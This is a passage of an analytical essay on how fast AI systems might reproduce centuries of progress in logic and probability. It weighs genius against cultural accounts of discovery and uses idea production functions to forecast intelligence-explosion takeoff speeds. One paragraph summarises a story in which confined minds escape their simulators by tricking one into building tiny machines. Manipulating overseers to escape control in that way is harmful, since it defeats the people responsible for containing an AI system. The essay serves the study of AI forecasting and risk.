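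In Henrich's formula, if every copy is perfect, α and β are both zero, so skill does not change. The population loses nothing, but it has no lucky variations to learn from, and adding more copies makes no difference. If the copies try different things and still lose nothing in transmission, α stays at zero but β is above zero. The critical population then falls below one, so even a single system could keep improving. It would only have to vary its attempts and recognise the best of them. Recognising the best is easier for proofs, which a computer can check, than for new ways of weighing evidence.

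Varied attempts may also be hard to get. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest compared time to a weaver. Models from different companies probably gave such similar answers because they had learned from similar text in similar ways. Writing metaphors is very different from doing mathematics, and developers can encourage variety by giving copies different information, tasks or goals. But the result suggests that a million AI researchers might explore far fewer ideas than a million people would.

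Sharing every result could make this worse. Derex and Boyd (2016) had people search for combinations of ingredients that would cure an imaginary virus. Groups whose members could see only some of each other's results found better cures than groups whose members could see all of them, because their members did not all follow the same early success. Slow post and different languages unintentionally gave human scholars the same benefit. A developer could get it by keeping teams of AI systems apart for a while and then comparing their results.

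Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans take the cultural view further in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They group large models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered, and they think it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model summarises a vast amount of human writing. If that were all the models did, AI would speed up invention roughly as printing did, and people would still have to do the inventing. The account explains well where the models' knowledge comes from. But unlike printing presses, AI systems now prove theorems that no person had managed to prove.

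*Machine Culture* (Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023), which Henrich co-wrote, argues that machines already take part in cultural evolution. Recommendation algorithms influence which ideas spread, chatbots pass knowledge on, and some programs create new things for people to copy, from game strategies to scientific results. Go is an example. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo appeared, and players began to make more moves that nobody had tried before. Thousands of professionals had missed these improvements despite studying the game all their lives, but they could learn from them within a few years once a program had shown that better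 moves existed.

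## Individual genius and the speed of discovery

Some people think science has often advanced because one exceptional person saw what a whole profession had overlooked, much as AlphaGo did in Go. On this view, a few discoveries need a rare kind of mind and would otherwise have come decades later, however many other people were working on the problem. If they are right, a better mind can replace decades of collective work, and an AI system that thought better than any human might find the next formal reasoning method without needing centuries.

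This goes further than the common belief that some scientists are much better than others, because it depends on what would have happened without the best ones. Nobody can rerun history without Einstein or Frege, but researchers have studied what happens when leading scientists die or lose their jobs, and how often two people independently make the same discovery.

### Einstein in his armchair

Yudkowsky's favourite example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *Einstein's Speed* (2008) points out that Einstein had almost no observations that conflicted with Newton's theory, apart from a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Einstein started from the principle that someone in a closed room cannot tell whether they feel heavy because the room is standing on a planet or because a rocket is accelerating it. He also required his theory to agree with laws physicists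 already trusted, such as the conservation of energy. Very few theories could meet these requirements, and he chose the simplest.

Yudkowsky thinks Einstein had learned from the known laws of physics what such laws tend to look like, so he knew where to search for the next one. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where nobody does this. Physicists there keep Newton's theory and add a correction for each new measurement that doesn't fit, until after many decades someone combines the corrections into Einstein's equations. The physicists then conclude that no one could have found the theory with less data.

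A related essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, puts this in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves a set of equally likely theories. Picking out one theory from 100 million therefore takes about 27 bits, and only about seven more would make you 99 per cent sure of it. Most of the evidence is needed to find the right theory to consider, and a mind that does this well needs far fewer experiments.

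Einstein's actual path was less direct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson commented that Einstein abandoned one of his main principles in 1913 and spent about two years on the wrong equations. They accounted for only about half of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was one of his reasons for returning to the principle. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Another reader added that Einstein's first prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight was also wrong. Every expedition that set out to test it before he found his mistake happened to fail.

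Yudkowsky also warns that people remember whoever reached the truth first, so we hear more about those who guessed correctly from very little evidence than about those who guessed wrongly by the same method. He thinks Einstein succeeded too many times for luck to explain it. But Einstein spent most of his last 30 years using much the same kind of reasoning to look for a unified theory of physics, and did not find one.

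Yudkowsky guesses in the essay that one person in a million has the raw intelligence to be a world-class genius, which meant at least 6,000 potential Einsteins in 2008. If he is right, that level of intelligence is much more common than great discoveries, which is another difficulty for the genius account. Something else, such as training, luck or the choice of problem, must then explain the difference.

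### A whole planet of clever people

The day after that essay, Yudkowsky published a short story, *That Alien Message*, to show what a mind much better than Einstein's might do. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and after six weeks people have a grid of about four million bits. They have ten years to study it before the next grid arrives.

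They soon suspect that the grid is a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. The second grid supports this, the third shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth they can predict nearly everything they see. The senders turn out to be slow-witted creatures who are running our universe on a computer. Humans eventually escape by tricking one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years on Earth, but only three days pass for the aliens after they start talking to us.

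Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein was far from using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligent reasoner watching a webcam video of a falling apple would already be considering general relativity after three frames, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

The story illustrates well how much a fast thinker could do between two events that seem close together to a slow one. It is weaker evidence for individual genius, because almost everyone on the planet works on the message for decades and they share their results. Someone who believes in cumulative culture could use the same story to argue the opposite. Yudkowsky also invented the aliens' physics, so he could ensure that elegant guesses were right.

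The claim about the apple has a different problem. Einstein relied on the facts that light always travels at the same speed and that all bodies fall alike, and three images of one apple show neither. His theory's predictions for a falling apple also differ from Newton's by only about one part in a billion. Yudkowsky himself says in the story that a bit carries no information about anything unconnected with it, and most of the bits in such a picture describe the apple's skin and the lighting. His argument that a machine could do better rests on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that requires infinite computing power because it weighs every hypothesis a computer could express, favouring the simplest. The argument shows that people are far below the theoretical limit, but not how close to it any real machine could get.

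These objections about data hardly matter for logic and probability, where most of the steps needed only thought. The important question there is how much thinking time a better mind would save.

### Losing a star

Scientific output is extremely uneven. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who write n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 people with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors, so that 100 people out of 10,000 write as much as the other 9,900. Later counts have usually found that output is less concentrated than Price suggested, but still highly concentrated.

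Large differences in scientific output can come from much smaller differences in ability. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that writing a paper depends on about eight abilities, such as choosing a good problem and knowing when to stop, and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50 per cent better at each would produce 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. Success also brings money, students and attention, which make further success easier. Shockley's arithmetic supports the case for fast takeoff, because modest improvements to several parts of an AI system could multiply in the same way.

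One way to test whether leading scientists are irreplaceable is to see whether their fields suffer when they die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. It compared more than 3,000 of their small research areas with similar areas whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21 per cent less in the area, while everyone else published about 9 per cent more. Total output rose by about 5 per cent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

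The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier work and were especially likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. So a leading scientist can slow a field down as well as speed it up. But the median star died at 61, probably after doing their best work, and the study can't show how the field would have developed if they had never lived. The researchers also warn against applying their results to subjects such as pure mathematics, where people work in very small groups.

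*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) found a different result when it compared the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists with those of wartime bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted, whereas losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists did by far the most harm. An LSE summary of the work cautions that science now depends much more on expensive equipment. The dismissals also harmed doctoral students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) estimated that a one-standard-deviation improvement in a mathematics faculty raised a doctoral student's chance of publishing in a top journal by 13 percentage points.

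The two sets of results are compatible, since a department can suffer badly from losing someone whom the wider field can replace. Many of the dismissed scientists also kept working in Britain or the United States, so Germany's loss was not necessarily a loss to science worldwide. Together, the studies support the view that exceptional people matter a great deal to those around them, but give little support to the stronger claim that the absence of one person can delay a whole subject by decades.

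### Discoveries that more than one person made

Multiple discovery is the usual argument against the genius account. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors both existed.

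The sociologist Robert K. Merton went further, claiming in 1961 that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that only those with a single discoverer need explaining. He argued that most of these would have been multiples too if the first person had not published and so stopped everyone else. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton saw scientists' anxiety about being first as evidence for this, because they behave as if somebody else is about to make the same discovery.

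Merton still saw a role for genius. He counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that 30 other people, between them, also made. On this view, a genius is someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise have taken a whole group of able scientists. An AI with Kelvin's ability would then be worth a large research group, even if it never found anything the group would have missed.

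Merton (1963) also attached a condition, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a considerable number of people are paying attention to the problem. The knowledge and tools needed for the arithmetic of dice existed for many centuries before a considerable number of people paid attention to it.

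A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter tried to correct this by checking about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had made a serious attempt or described a workable idea, and for 72 (38 per cent), more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded.

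Ordinary research produces far fewer multiples. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy reviewed several studies and estimated that another team independently makes the same discovery for only 2 or 3 per cent of papers. If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will publish it in the next 20 years. If more competition raises the yearly chance to 10 per cent, the chance that nobody will publish it in that time falls to 12 per cent.

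Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Many early steps in probability and logic were like that. He also mentions Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems, but no one Diaconis had asked in America could help.

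### A matter of luck

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton offered a third reading, in which chance plays a large part. It builds on a comparison that Price made in 1963. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. The probability that k people reach for any particular apple is very nearly

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!,

where μ is the average number of people per apple, here 1. About 368 apples get no one, 368 get one person, 184 get two, 61 get three and 15 get four. Merton's collection included 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four, which is remarkably close. Simonton fitted the same formula to larger collections from the 1970s onwards.

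If discovery works like this, a single discoverer needs no special explanation. In this model, more than a third of the discoveries that anyone makes have two or more discoverers, roughly as in Potter's sample, and most of the rest have only one by chance. More importantly, nobody makes 37 per cent of the discoveries that are already possible.

The good fit does not prove that scientists search at random, since other processes could produce similar numbers. Counting is also difficult, because two people who seem to have made the same discovery may have made rather different ones, as happened in the history of logic.

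### Multiple discovery in logic and probability

Many of the important steps in formal methods had at least two discoverers.

| Discovery | Who and when | Gap | How independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Legendre published in 1805, Gauss in 1809 | 4 years | Probably independent, though both drew on the same astronomy |
| Mathematical treatments of logic | Boole and De Morgan, 1847 | Under a year | Partly: they were friends, and their systems differ |
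| Quantifiers | Frege, 1879; Peirce and his student O. H. Mitchell, 1883 | 4 years | Almost certainly independent |
| Definition of a mechanical method | Church, Turing and Emil Post, 1936 | Under a year | Turing worked independently; Post knew Church's work but not Turing's |
| Betting argument for the rules of probability | Ramsey wrote in 1926, de Finetti published in 1931 | 5 years | Independent |

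Gauss said that he had been using least squares since 1795, which infuriated Legendre. If Gauss was right, he was ten years ahead, but the rest of the world learned the method from Legendre.

Boole and De Morgan are the weakest case. They had written to each other for years, and a public quarrel between De Morgan and the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton encouraged Boole to write his book. De Morgan asked not to see Boole's work until he had finished his own. But Boole's algebra and De Morgan's extended syllogism were too different for either to have fully replaced the other.

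One of Peirce's students listed Frege's book in a bibliography, so Peirce's group had heard of it. But there is no sign that they took anything from it, and their notation looks completely different from Frege's.

The most striking example is from 1936, when Post, a teacher in New York, described a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking or erasing them according to fixed instructions. His description is almost exactly Turing's machine, and neither man knew about the other's version. Post had also reached the main ideas behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem by 1921, ten years before Gödel, but had not published them. But all these men were working on problems that Hilbert, Russell and Whitehead had made famous.

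Ramsey and de Finetti are the clearest example of independent discovery, since they worked in different countries and languages and started from different debates. Ramsey died in 1930, aged 26, and his paper was published in 1931, the same year as de Finetti's first account.

So if any one of these people had never lived, something similar would probably have appeared within a few years. Neglect caused much longer delays. For centuries hardly anyone read the first correct solution to the problem of points or understood Stoic logic, and later thinkers had to rediscover both.

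Aristotle's logic is the best candidate for a discovery that no one else was close to making. He said he had found no earlier work on reasoning to build on. Chrysippus developed a different system in the same tradition about a century later, and Dignāga's theory of good reasons came more than 800 years after Aristotle. No other ancient civilisation is known to have studied arguments by replacing their terms with letters. Jacob Bernoulli also seems to have had no competitor for the law of large numbers, though he thought about it for 20 years.

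Lemley notes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that when a technology has a single inventor, the cause is often an accident or an experimental mistake. That cannot explain Aristotle's logic. Merton's explanation works better within Greece, where later logicians could read Aristotle, but it doesn't work for places his work had not reached. Genius is one possible explanation. Another is that Greece had an unusual combination of formal debate and mathematical proof, and only a handful of people in a position to use it. With so few people looking, most discoveries would be made by one person or by nobody.

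### Why ability still matters

When two people make the same discovery within a few years, it shows that the necessary knowledge was available, but not that anyone with that knowledge could have made the discovery. In 1805, thousands of people knew enough mathematics to understand least squares, but the two who published it were among the best mathematicians in Europe. Gauss, Turing and Ramsey all made other major discoveries, so their reputations do not depend on the discoveries in the table.

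Suppose that a problem gets gradually easier as people develop better notation and prove related results, and that the ablest person working on it solves it first. Someone nearly as able will solve it a few years later, while an average mathematician might need another 50 years of progress. Multiple discoveries would then be common, even though ability still mattered enormously. The time between Legendre's and Gauss's discoveries helps us estimate how long we would have waited without one of them, but not how long we would have waited without anyone of their ability.

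Someone as far above Gauss as Gauss was above an average mathematician might have found least squares a century earlier. The historical record contains no such person, so we also can't use multiple discovery to estimate how much faster a superhuman reasoner would be.

### 1,000 Einsteins or 10,000 average scientists

People who argue about AI sometimes ask whether a group of Einsteins would contribute more to science than a group of average scientists ten times as large. If contributions add up, the answer depends on whether one Einstein contributes more than ten average scientists. By Price's rule, the top 100 scientists in a group of 10,000 each write, on average, about 99 times as many papers as each of the others, so the Einsteins would contribute far more. That ratio is too high, since leading scientists have more assistants and get some of the credit for other people's work, but the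 true ratio could be much lower and still exceed ten.

For a single hard problem, the chance of at least one success among N people who try independently is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

where p is each person's chance. If an average scientist has one chance in 10,000, then 10,000 of them have a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem. If an Einstein has one chance in 100, then 1,000 Einsteins are almost certain to solve it. But if the problem is beyond average scientists altogether, p is zero and any number of them will fail.

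Other work needs many people. London's parish clerks did not have to be geniuses to record the deaths that Graunt used, and a thousand people like Einstein might have done it less well. Larger groups may also be better at finding neglected questions if their members have different interests. A thousand people who thought exactly like Einstein might all have missed Bell's theorem, as he did.

The Einsteins are probably the better choice for a problem that somebody has already stated, such as how to divide the stakes in an interrupted game. It is much less clear that they would have thought to ask about dice in the first place. Neglect caused much of the delay in developing formal methods, so their history is weaker evidence for the importance of ability than a list of famous names suggests.

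### Better minds and more copies

The speed of takeoff depends both on whether discovery comes mainly from individual genius or from culture and on what AI adds. Genius seems to imply a fast takeoff and culture a slow one, but developers might build a few systems that think better than any human, or they might run an enormous number of copies of a system that is only as good as an ordinary researcher.

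| | A few better minds | Many copies of an ordinary mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Genius drives discovery** | Fast: the systems take steps that people would not have taken for decades | Slow: extra copies cannot solve the problems that matter most |
| **Accumulated culture drives discovery** | Slow: a few minds add little to what a whole civilisation can do | Fast if the copies explore different ideas and share results; slow if they all think alike |

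A fast takeoff, meaning one that takes years rather than decades, is therefore possible under either account, because AI could remove either obstacle to human progress. If genius drives discovery, human progress was slow partly because exceptional people are rare, die and cannot be copied. If culture drives discovery, progress was slow partly because few people could study these subjects and their work reached few others.

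Someone who attributes discovery to individual genius can expect a slow takeoff on those grounds only if AI systems are numerous but never exceptional, while someone who attributes it to culture has to expect either a few brilliant systems working mostly alone or many that keep having the same ideas. If a system is both better than the best human researchers and cheap to copy, both need a separate reason to expect a slow takeoff, such as experiments that take years, a shortage of computers, or problems that get harder faster than the systems improve.

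## Turning centuries of work into a forecast

Kolmogorov published his axioms of probability 279 years after Pascal and Fermat wrote their letters. AI systems could have taken two months, a year and a half, or 28 years to do the same work, depending on how much we assume progress speeds up when researchers are more numerous, think faster or know more to begin with.

### The idea production function

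Economists express these assumptions in an idea production function, a formula for how quickly knowledge grows. The usual version goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

- A is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology.
- dA/dt is how fast A is growing.
- L is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many to double the pace, because people duplicate one another's work.
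- φ (phi) is how existing knowledge affects the pace. If φ is positive, discoveries make later ones easier, as Peano's notation did for logicians. If φ is negative, they leave only harder ones to find.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

In the past, new knowledge increased the number of researchers only slowly, mainly by feeding a larger population. AI could make this link much more direct. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains the case in which A is the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The formula then becomes

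dA/dt = k × A^(λ + φ),

where k is another constant. Progress is faster than exponential if λ + φ is above 1, exponential if it is exactly 1, and slower if it is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ + φ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
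|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 23 years | 75 years |

In the top row, A's doubling time shrinks so quickly that A would become infinite after about 3.4 years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Something would interrupt the process first, though perhaps only after A had grown enormously.

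### 279 years at machine speed

The same formula can convert historical time into machine time. Suppose that at every stage between 1654 and 1933 there had been n times as many people working on probability, and that each had thought s times as fast. The extra people multiply the pace by n^λ. The extra speed multiplies it by s, with no exponent, because a faster thinker reaches every step sooner without duplicating anyone's work. The new time is

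279 years / (s × n^λ).

φ makes no difference here, because the faster workforce passes through the same levels of knowledge in the same order. If the workers also improved themselves along the way, they would finish even sooner.

| Speed (s) | Numbers (n) | λ | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.5 | About 64 days |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.2 | About 1.4 years |
| 10 | Any | 0 (no gain from numbers) | About 28 years |

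The 50 is Yudkowsky's guess, which allows for the time fast-thinking AI researchers would spend waiting for experiments. The other values are only illustrations, since nobody has measured λ for the invention of reasoning methods.

If a tenth of the 279 years was spent waiting for data from the outside world, and faster thinking can't shorten that wait, then no increase in the speed or number of thinkers can get the total below about 28 years. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the same arithmetic for computer programs. If nine-tenths of a program's steps can run faster but the rest can't, the whole program can become at most ten times faster.

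It is hard to say how much of the history of probability was waiting of this kind. Three of the steps after 1654 needed new data, and the gaps before them add up to 86 years, or 31 per cent of the period, but most of that time was not spent waiting for data. Galton collected many of his family records within months by offering cash prizes. Graunt is a better example, because he needed decades of burial records, which no amount of cleverness could have produced sooner. An AI system starts with far more stored data than Graunt had, so it might wait very little for a method that depends on thought. A method that could be tested only by following patients for 20 years would still take at least that long to test.

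### Why speed and numbers are not interchangeable

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that some discoveries have to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Extra people help with work that can be done in parallel, but only faster thinking shortens a chain of ideas in which each depends on the last.

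The benefit of faster thinking depends on the subject. Yudkowsky notes that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are the bottleneck. Astronomers book every minute on a large telescope, so if they thought twice as fast, they would mostly spend the extra time waiting for the telescope. He puts theoretical mathematics at the opposite extreme, because it is limited almost entirely by how fast people think. Most of the history of logic and probability is closer to mathematics than to astronomy, so the full value of s is more reasonable there than in most sciences.

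Yudkowsky thinks that human science gains "ludicrously" little from extra scientists, and that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people. If this is because discoveries must happen in order, a large AI workforce will have the same problem, but if the cause is bureaucracy or the slowness of explaining ideas in speech, AI systems might avoid much of the problem. He favours the second explanation. Part of his evidence was Garry Kasparov's chess victory over thousands of opponents, but he later added a note that Kasparov had apparently been reading their discussion forum. Since they couldn't see his thoughts, the game is weaker evidence about crowds than Yudkowsky first believed.

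Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to the n^λ in the standard formula because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, try them out and build on the results.

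For example, with a trillion times as many people and λ = 0.5, the formula implies that ordinary humans could have gone from Pascal to Kolmogorov in about two and a half hours, which is less time than it takes to read Bernoulli's book. Counting steps gives a more realistic limit. The probability table has 14 steps after the letters of 1654, up to and including Kolmogorov's axioms. If each needed at least a year of thought and had to follow the one before, they would take at least 14 years at human speed, or about 102 days at 50 times human speed, however many copies were working. That is longer than the 64 days in the table. Some of the steps could have happened in parallel, but a year each is not a generous allowance, since Bernoulli thought about his theorem for 20 years.

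Trammell thinks that AI systems doing research could bring a large one-time gain, because copies of a system are easier to coordinate than people. After that, progress would depend on how quickly the systems got better at dividing up work. If their division of work improves as fast as the workforce grows, the standard formula still holds. If it improves more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or growth may rise to a higher rate and stay there.

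### A rough count of researcher-years

Very few people worked on probability for most of the period, and many of them had other jobs. Fermat, for example, was a lawyer. Here is one guess at the total research effort between 1654 and 1933.

| Period | Average number at work (full-time equivalent) | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1654–1750 | 3 | About 300 |
| 1750–1850 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1850–1900 | 30 | 1,500 |
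| 1900–1933 | 200 | 6,600 |

This comes to roughly 10,000 researcher-years, about 70 per cent of them after 1900. The headcounts are not based on any census, and the true total could easily be 2,000 or 50,000, depending partly on whether you count the astronomers and insurance clerks who used the methods and occasionally improved them.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level AI research at about today's running costs, the computers available to one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. One million of these, working at human speed, would do 10,000 researcher-years of work in under four days.

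They would finish the job in four days only if λ were 1. On this count, an average of 36 people were working at any time, so a million is about 28,000 times as many. If that multiple applied throughout the period, the work would take about 1.7 years with λ = 0.5 and about 36 years with λ = 0.2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 for technology in general, which would give about seven weeks.

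Uncertainty about the headcount matters much less than this. With λ = 0.5, a true total of 2,000 researcher-years would shorten the time from 1.7 years to about nine months, and a total of 50,000 would lengthen it to 3.7 years. Historians could improve the count by searching letters and membership lists, but even with a perfect count, the forecast would still range from days to decades.

### Can the dates reveal whether ideas got harder?

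The gaps between milestones shrank. The five steps after Pascal's letters took from 1654 to 1763, or about 22 years each. The five after Galton's regression took from 1886 to 1933, or about 9 years each, which is 2.3 times as fast. It might seem that we could infer φ from this spacing, since the gaps should have grown longer if ideas had been getting harder to find.

But the number of people working on these problems also grew, by about 39 times on the rough count above. If λ is 0.5, the extra people alone should have made progress 6.2 times as fast. The actual increase was much smaller, so ideas must have become harder to find, and φ is negative. If λ is 0.2, the extra people account for a 2.1-fold increase, which is slightly less than the actual one, so φ is slightly positive. The sign of φ therefore depends on λ, which we can't determine from these dates.

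This calculation also treats every step as the same size. Yudkowsky had the same problem when he argued that brain improvements had not become increasingly hard to evolve, since the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one before. He imagined a critic replying, "you just picked three named markers on the fossil record". The two changes may not have been equally large. Yudkowsky could at least point to skull measurements, but no one has a similar measure of whether Frege's quantifiers were a bigger advance than Boole's algebra.

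Knowledge has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can change the apparent shape of progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of winning, because every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. Tadepalli (2026) makes a related point about AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Because the level of technology has no natural unit, data can determine certain ratios between the exponents but not each exponent separately.

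### Choosing the dates and the examples

The period from 1654 to 1933 is only one possible choice. Starting with *De Vetula* would make it nearly 700 years, and stopping at Bernoulli's theorem would make it 59. The choice of dates matters even more for logic. Under the assumptions that turned 279 years into 64 days, the time from Aristotle to Turing becomes about 17 months, and from Boole to Turing about three weeks. Earlier start dates mostly add years in which hardly anyone was working on the problem.

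Even with the dates settled, a single long wait is weak evidence of how long such waits usually are. Between Pacioli's book and Pascal's letters, 160 years passed without a well-known solution to the problem of points. If the chance of someone solving it was the same every year, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average wait for such a problem runs from about 53 years to about 3,100 years. More examples would narrow the range, but probability, statistics and logic are not independent examples, because they developed largely in the same few countries and often through the work of the same people.

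These inventions are also not a random sample. People arguing that invention is slow naturally choose slow inventions. Claude Shannon founded information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, largely in one paper in 1948, though he built on work from the 1920s. Including information theory would make formal methods look much quicker to invent. But any list of completed inventions leaves out those that nobody has managed yet, and some of these may be harder than anything on the list.

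### Flatline or explosion

Yudkowsky doubts on theoretical grounds that AI progress would continue at anything like a human pace. In December 2008 he wrote that a process of improvement applied to itself should "either flatline or blow up". According to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a summary of his essay, progress on a human scale is extremely unlikely because it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

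The simple formula partly supports him, because steady exponential growth needs λ + φ to be exactly 1. But values close to 1 give nearly the same result for a long time. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 8.6 years when λ + φ is 1.05, 10 years when it is 1, and 11.7 years when it is 0.95. Growth continues even when λ + φ is well below 1. At 0.5, A eventually grows as the square of the time, which is slower than exponential.

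By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating this as an open problem. He described three possibilities, which he called fizzle, combustion and explosion. In a fizzle, easy improvements run out and a million brilliant machines achieve little more than one. In combustion, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, perhaps until it doubles in a month to a year. In an explosion, a single system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else. He favoured the explosion view, but said researchers needed to work out what each view implied about the past and check whether it was true.

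### Logarithmic returns

One of Yudkowsky's readers, Phil Goetz, replied to the 2008 essay with an argument from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Goetz thought that knowledge speeds up its own growth only when it keeps spreading into new subjects. People who stay with one subject, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns, so they need ever larger increases in resources for the same amount of progress. On this view, an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would have the same problem.

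The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt explains how Rescher reached this conclusion in 1978. Rescher observed that the resources going into science grew exponentially while the number of first-rate discoveries grew only linearly, as you would expect if discoveries increase with the logarithm of resources. If ten times the resources produce one extra unit of progress, the next unit takes a hundred times the original resources, and the one after that a thousand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)* describes a more general version of his law, in which knowledge is the logarithm of the available information.

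*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the idea on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total. Rescher's law held for both subjects once they were established, but when they were young, the number of first-rate contributors was closer to the square root of the total. If a field grows from 100 people to 10,000, a square-root law gives ten times as many first-rate contributors, while Rescher's logarithmic law gives only twice as many. Cotton-Barratt's own theory also predicts higher returns at the start of a field, which matters here because a new reasoning method would probably start a new field, as probability did. The number of leading contributors is a crude measure of progress, though, and when Wagner-Döbler counted theorems and formulas instead, returns were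 constant or even increasing.

Logarithmic returns also do not rule out an explosion, because a discovery can multiply AI systems' productivity instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose AI systems make one more important discovery each time the total research ever done doubles. If each discovery makes them three times as productive, each doubling will take less time than the last, and progress will accelerate. If each makes them only one and a half times as productive, each doubling will take longer. The number of discoveries follows Rescher's law in both cases. Cotton-Barratt similarly thinks that the steady exponential improvement of computer chips and the falling returns in drug research could have the same underlying cause.

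### Harder ideas and the returns to research

Researchers who study AI takeoff usually combine these effects in one number, the returns to research effort, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. When φ is below 1, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. r is easier to estimate than φ because, over a long period of steady growth, it is roughly the growth rate of output divided by that of research effort.

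The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Thorstad cites their result for computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

This is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. Effort doubled slightly more than four times over the period, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. If better chips had supplied proportionally more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated even though each new idea was harder to find. Progress was limited because chips did not design their own successors and each generation needed new factories.

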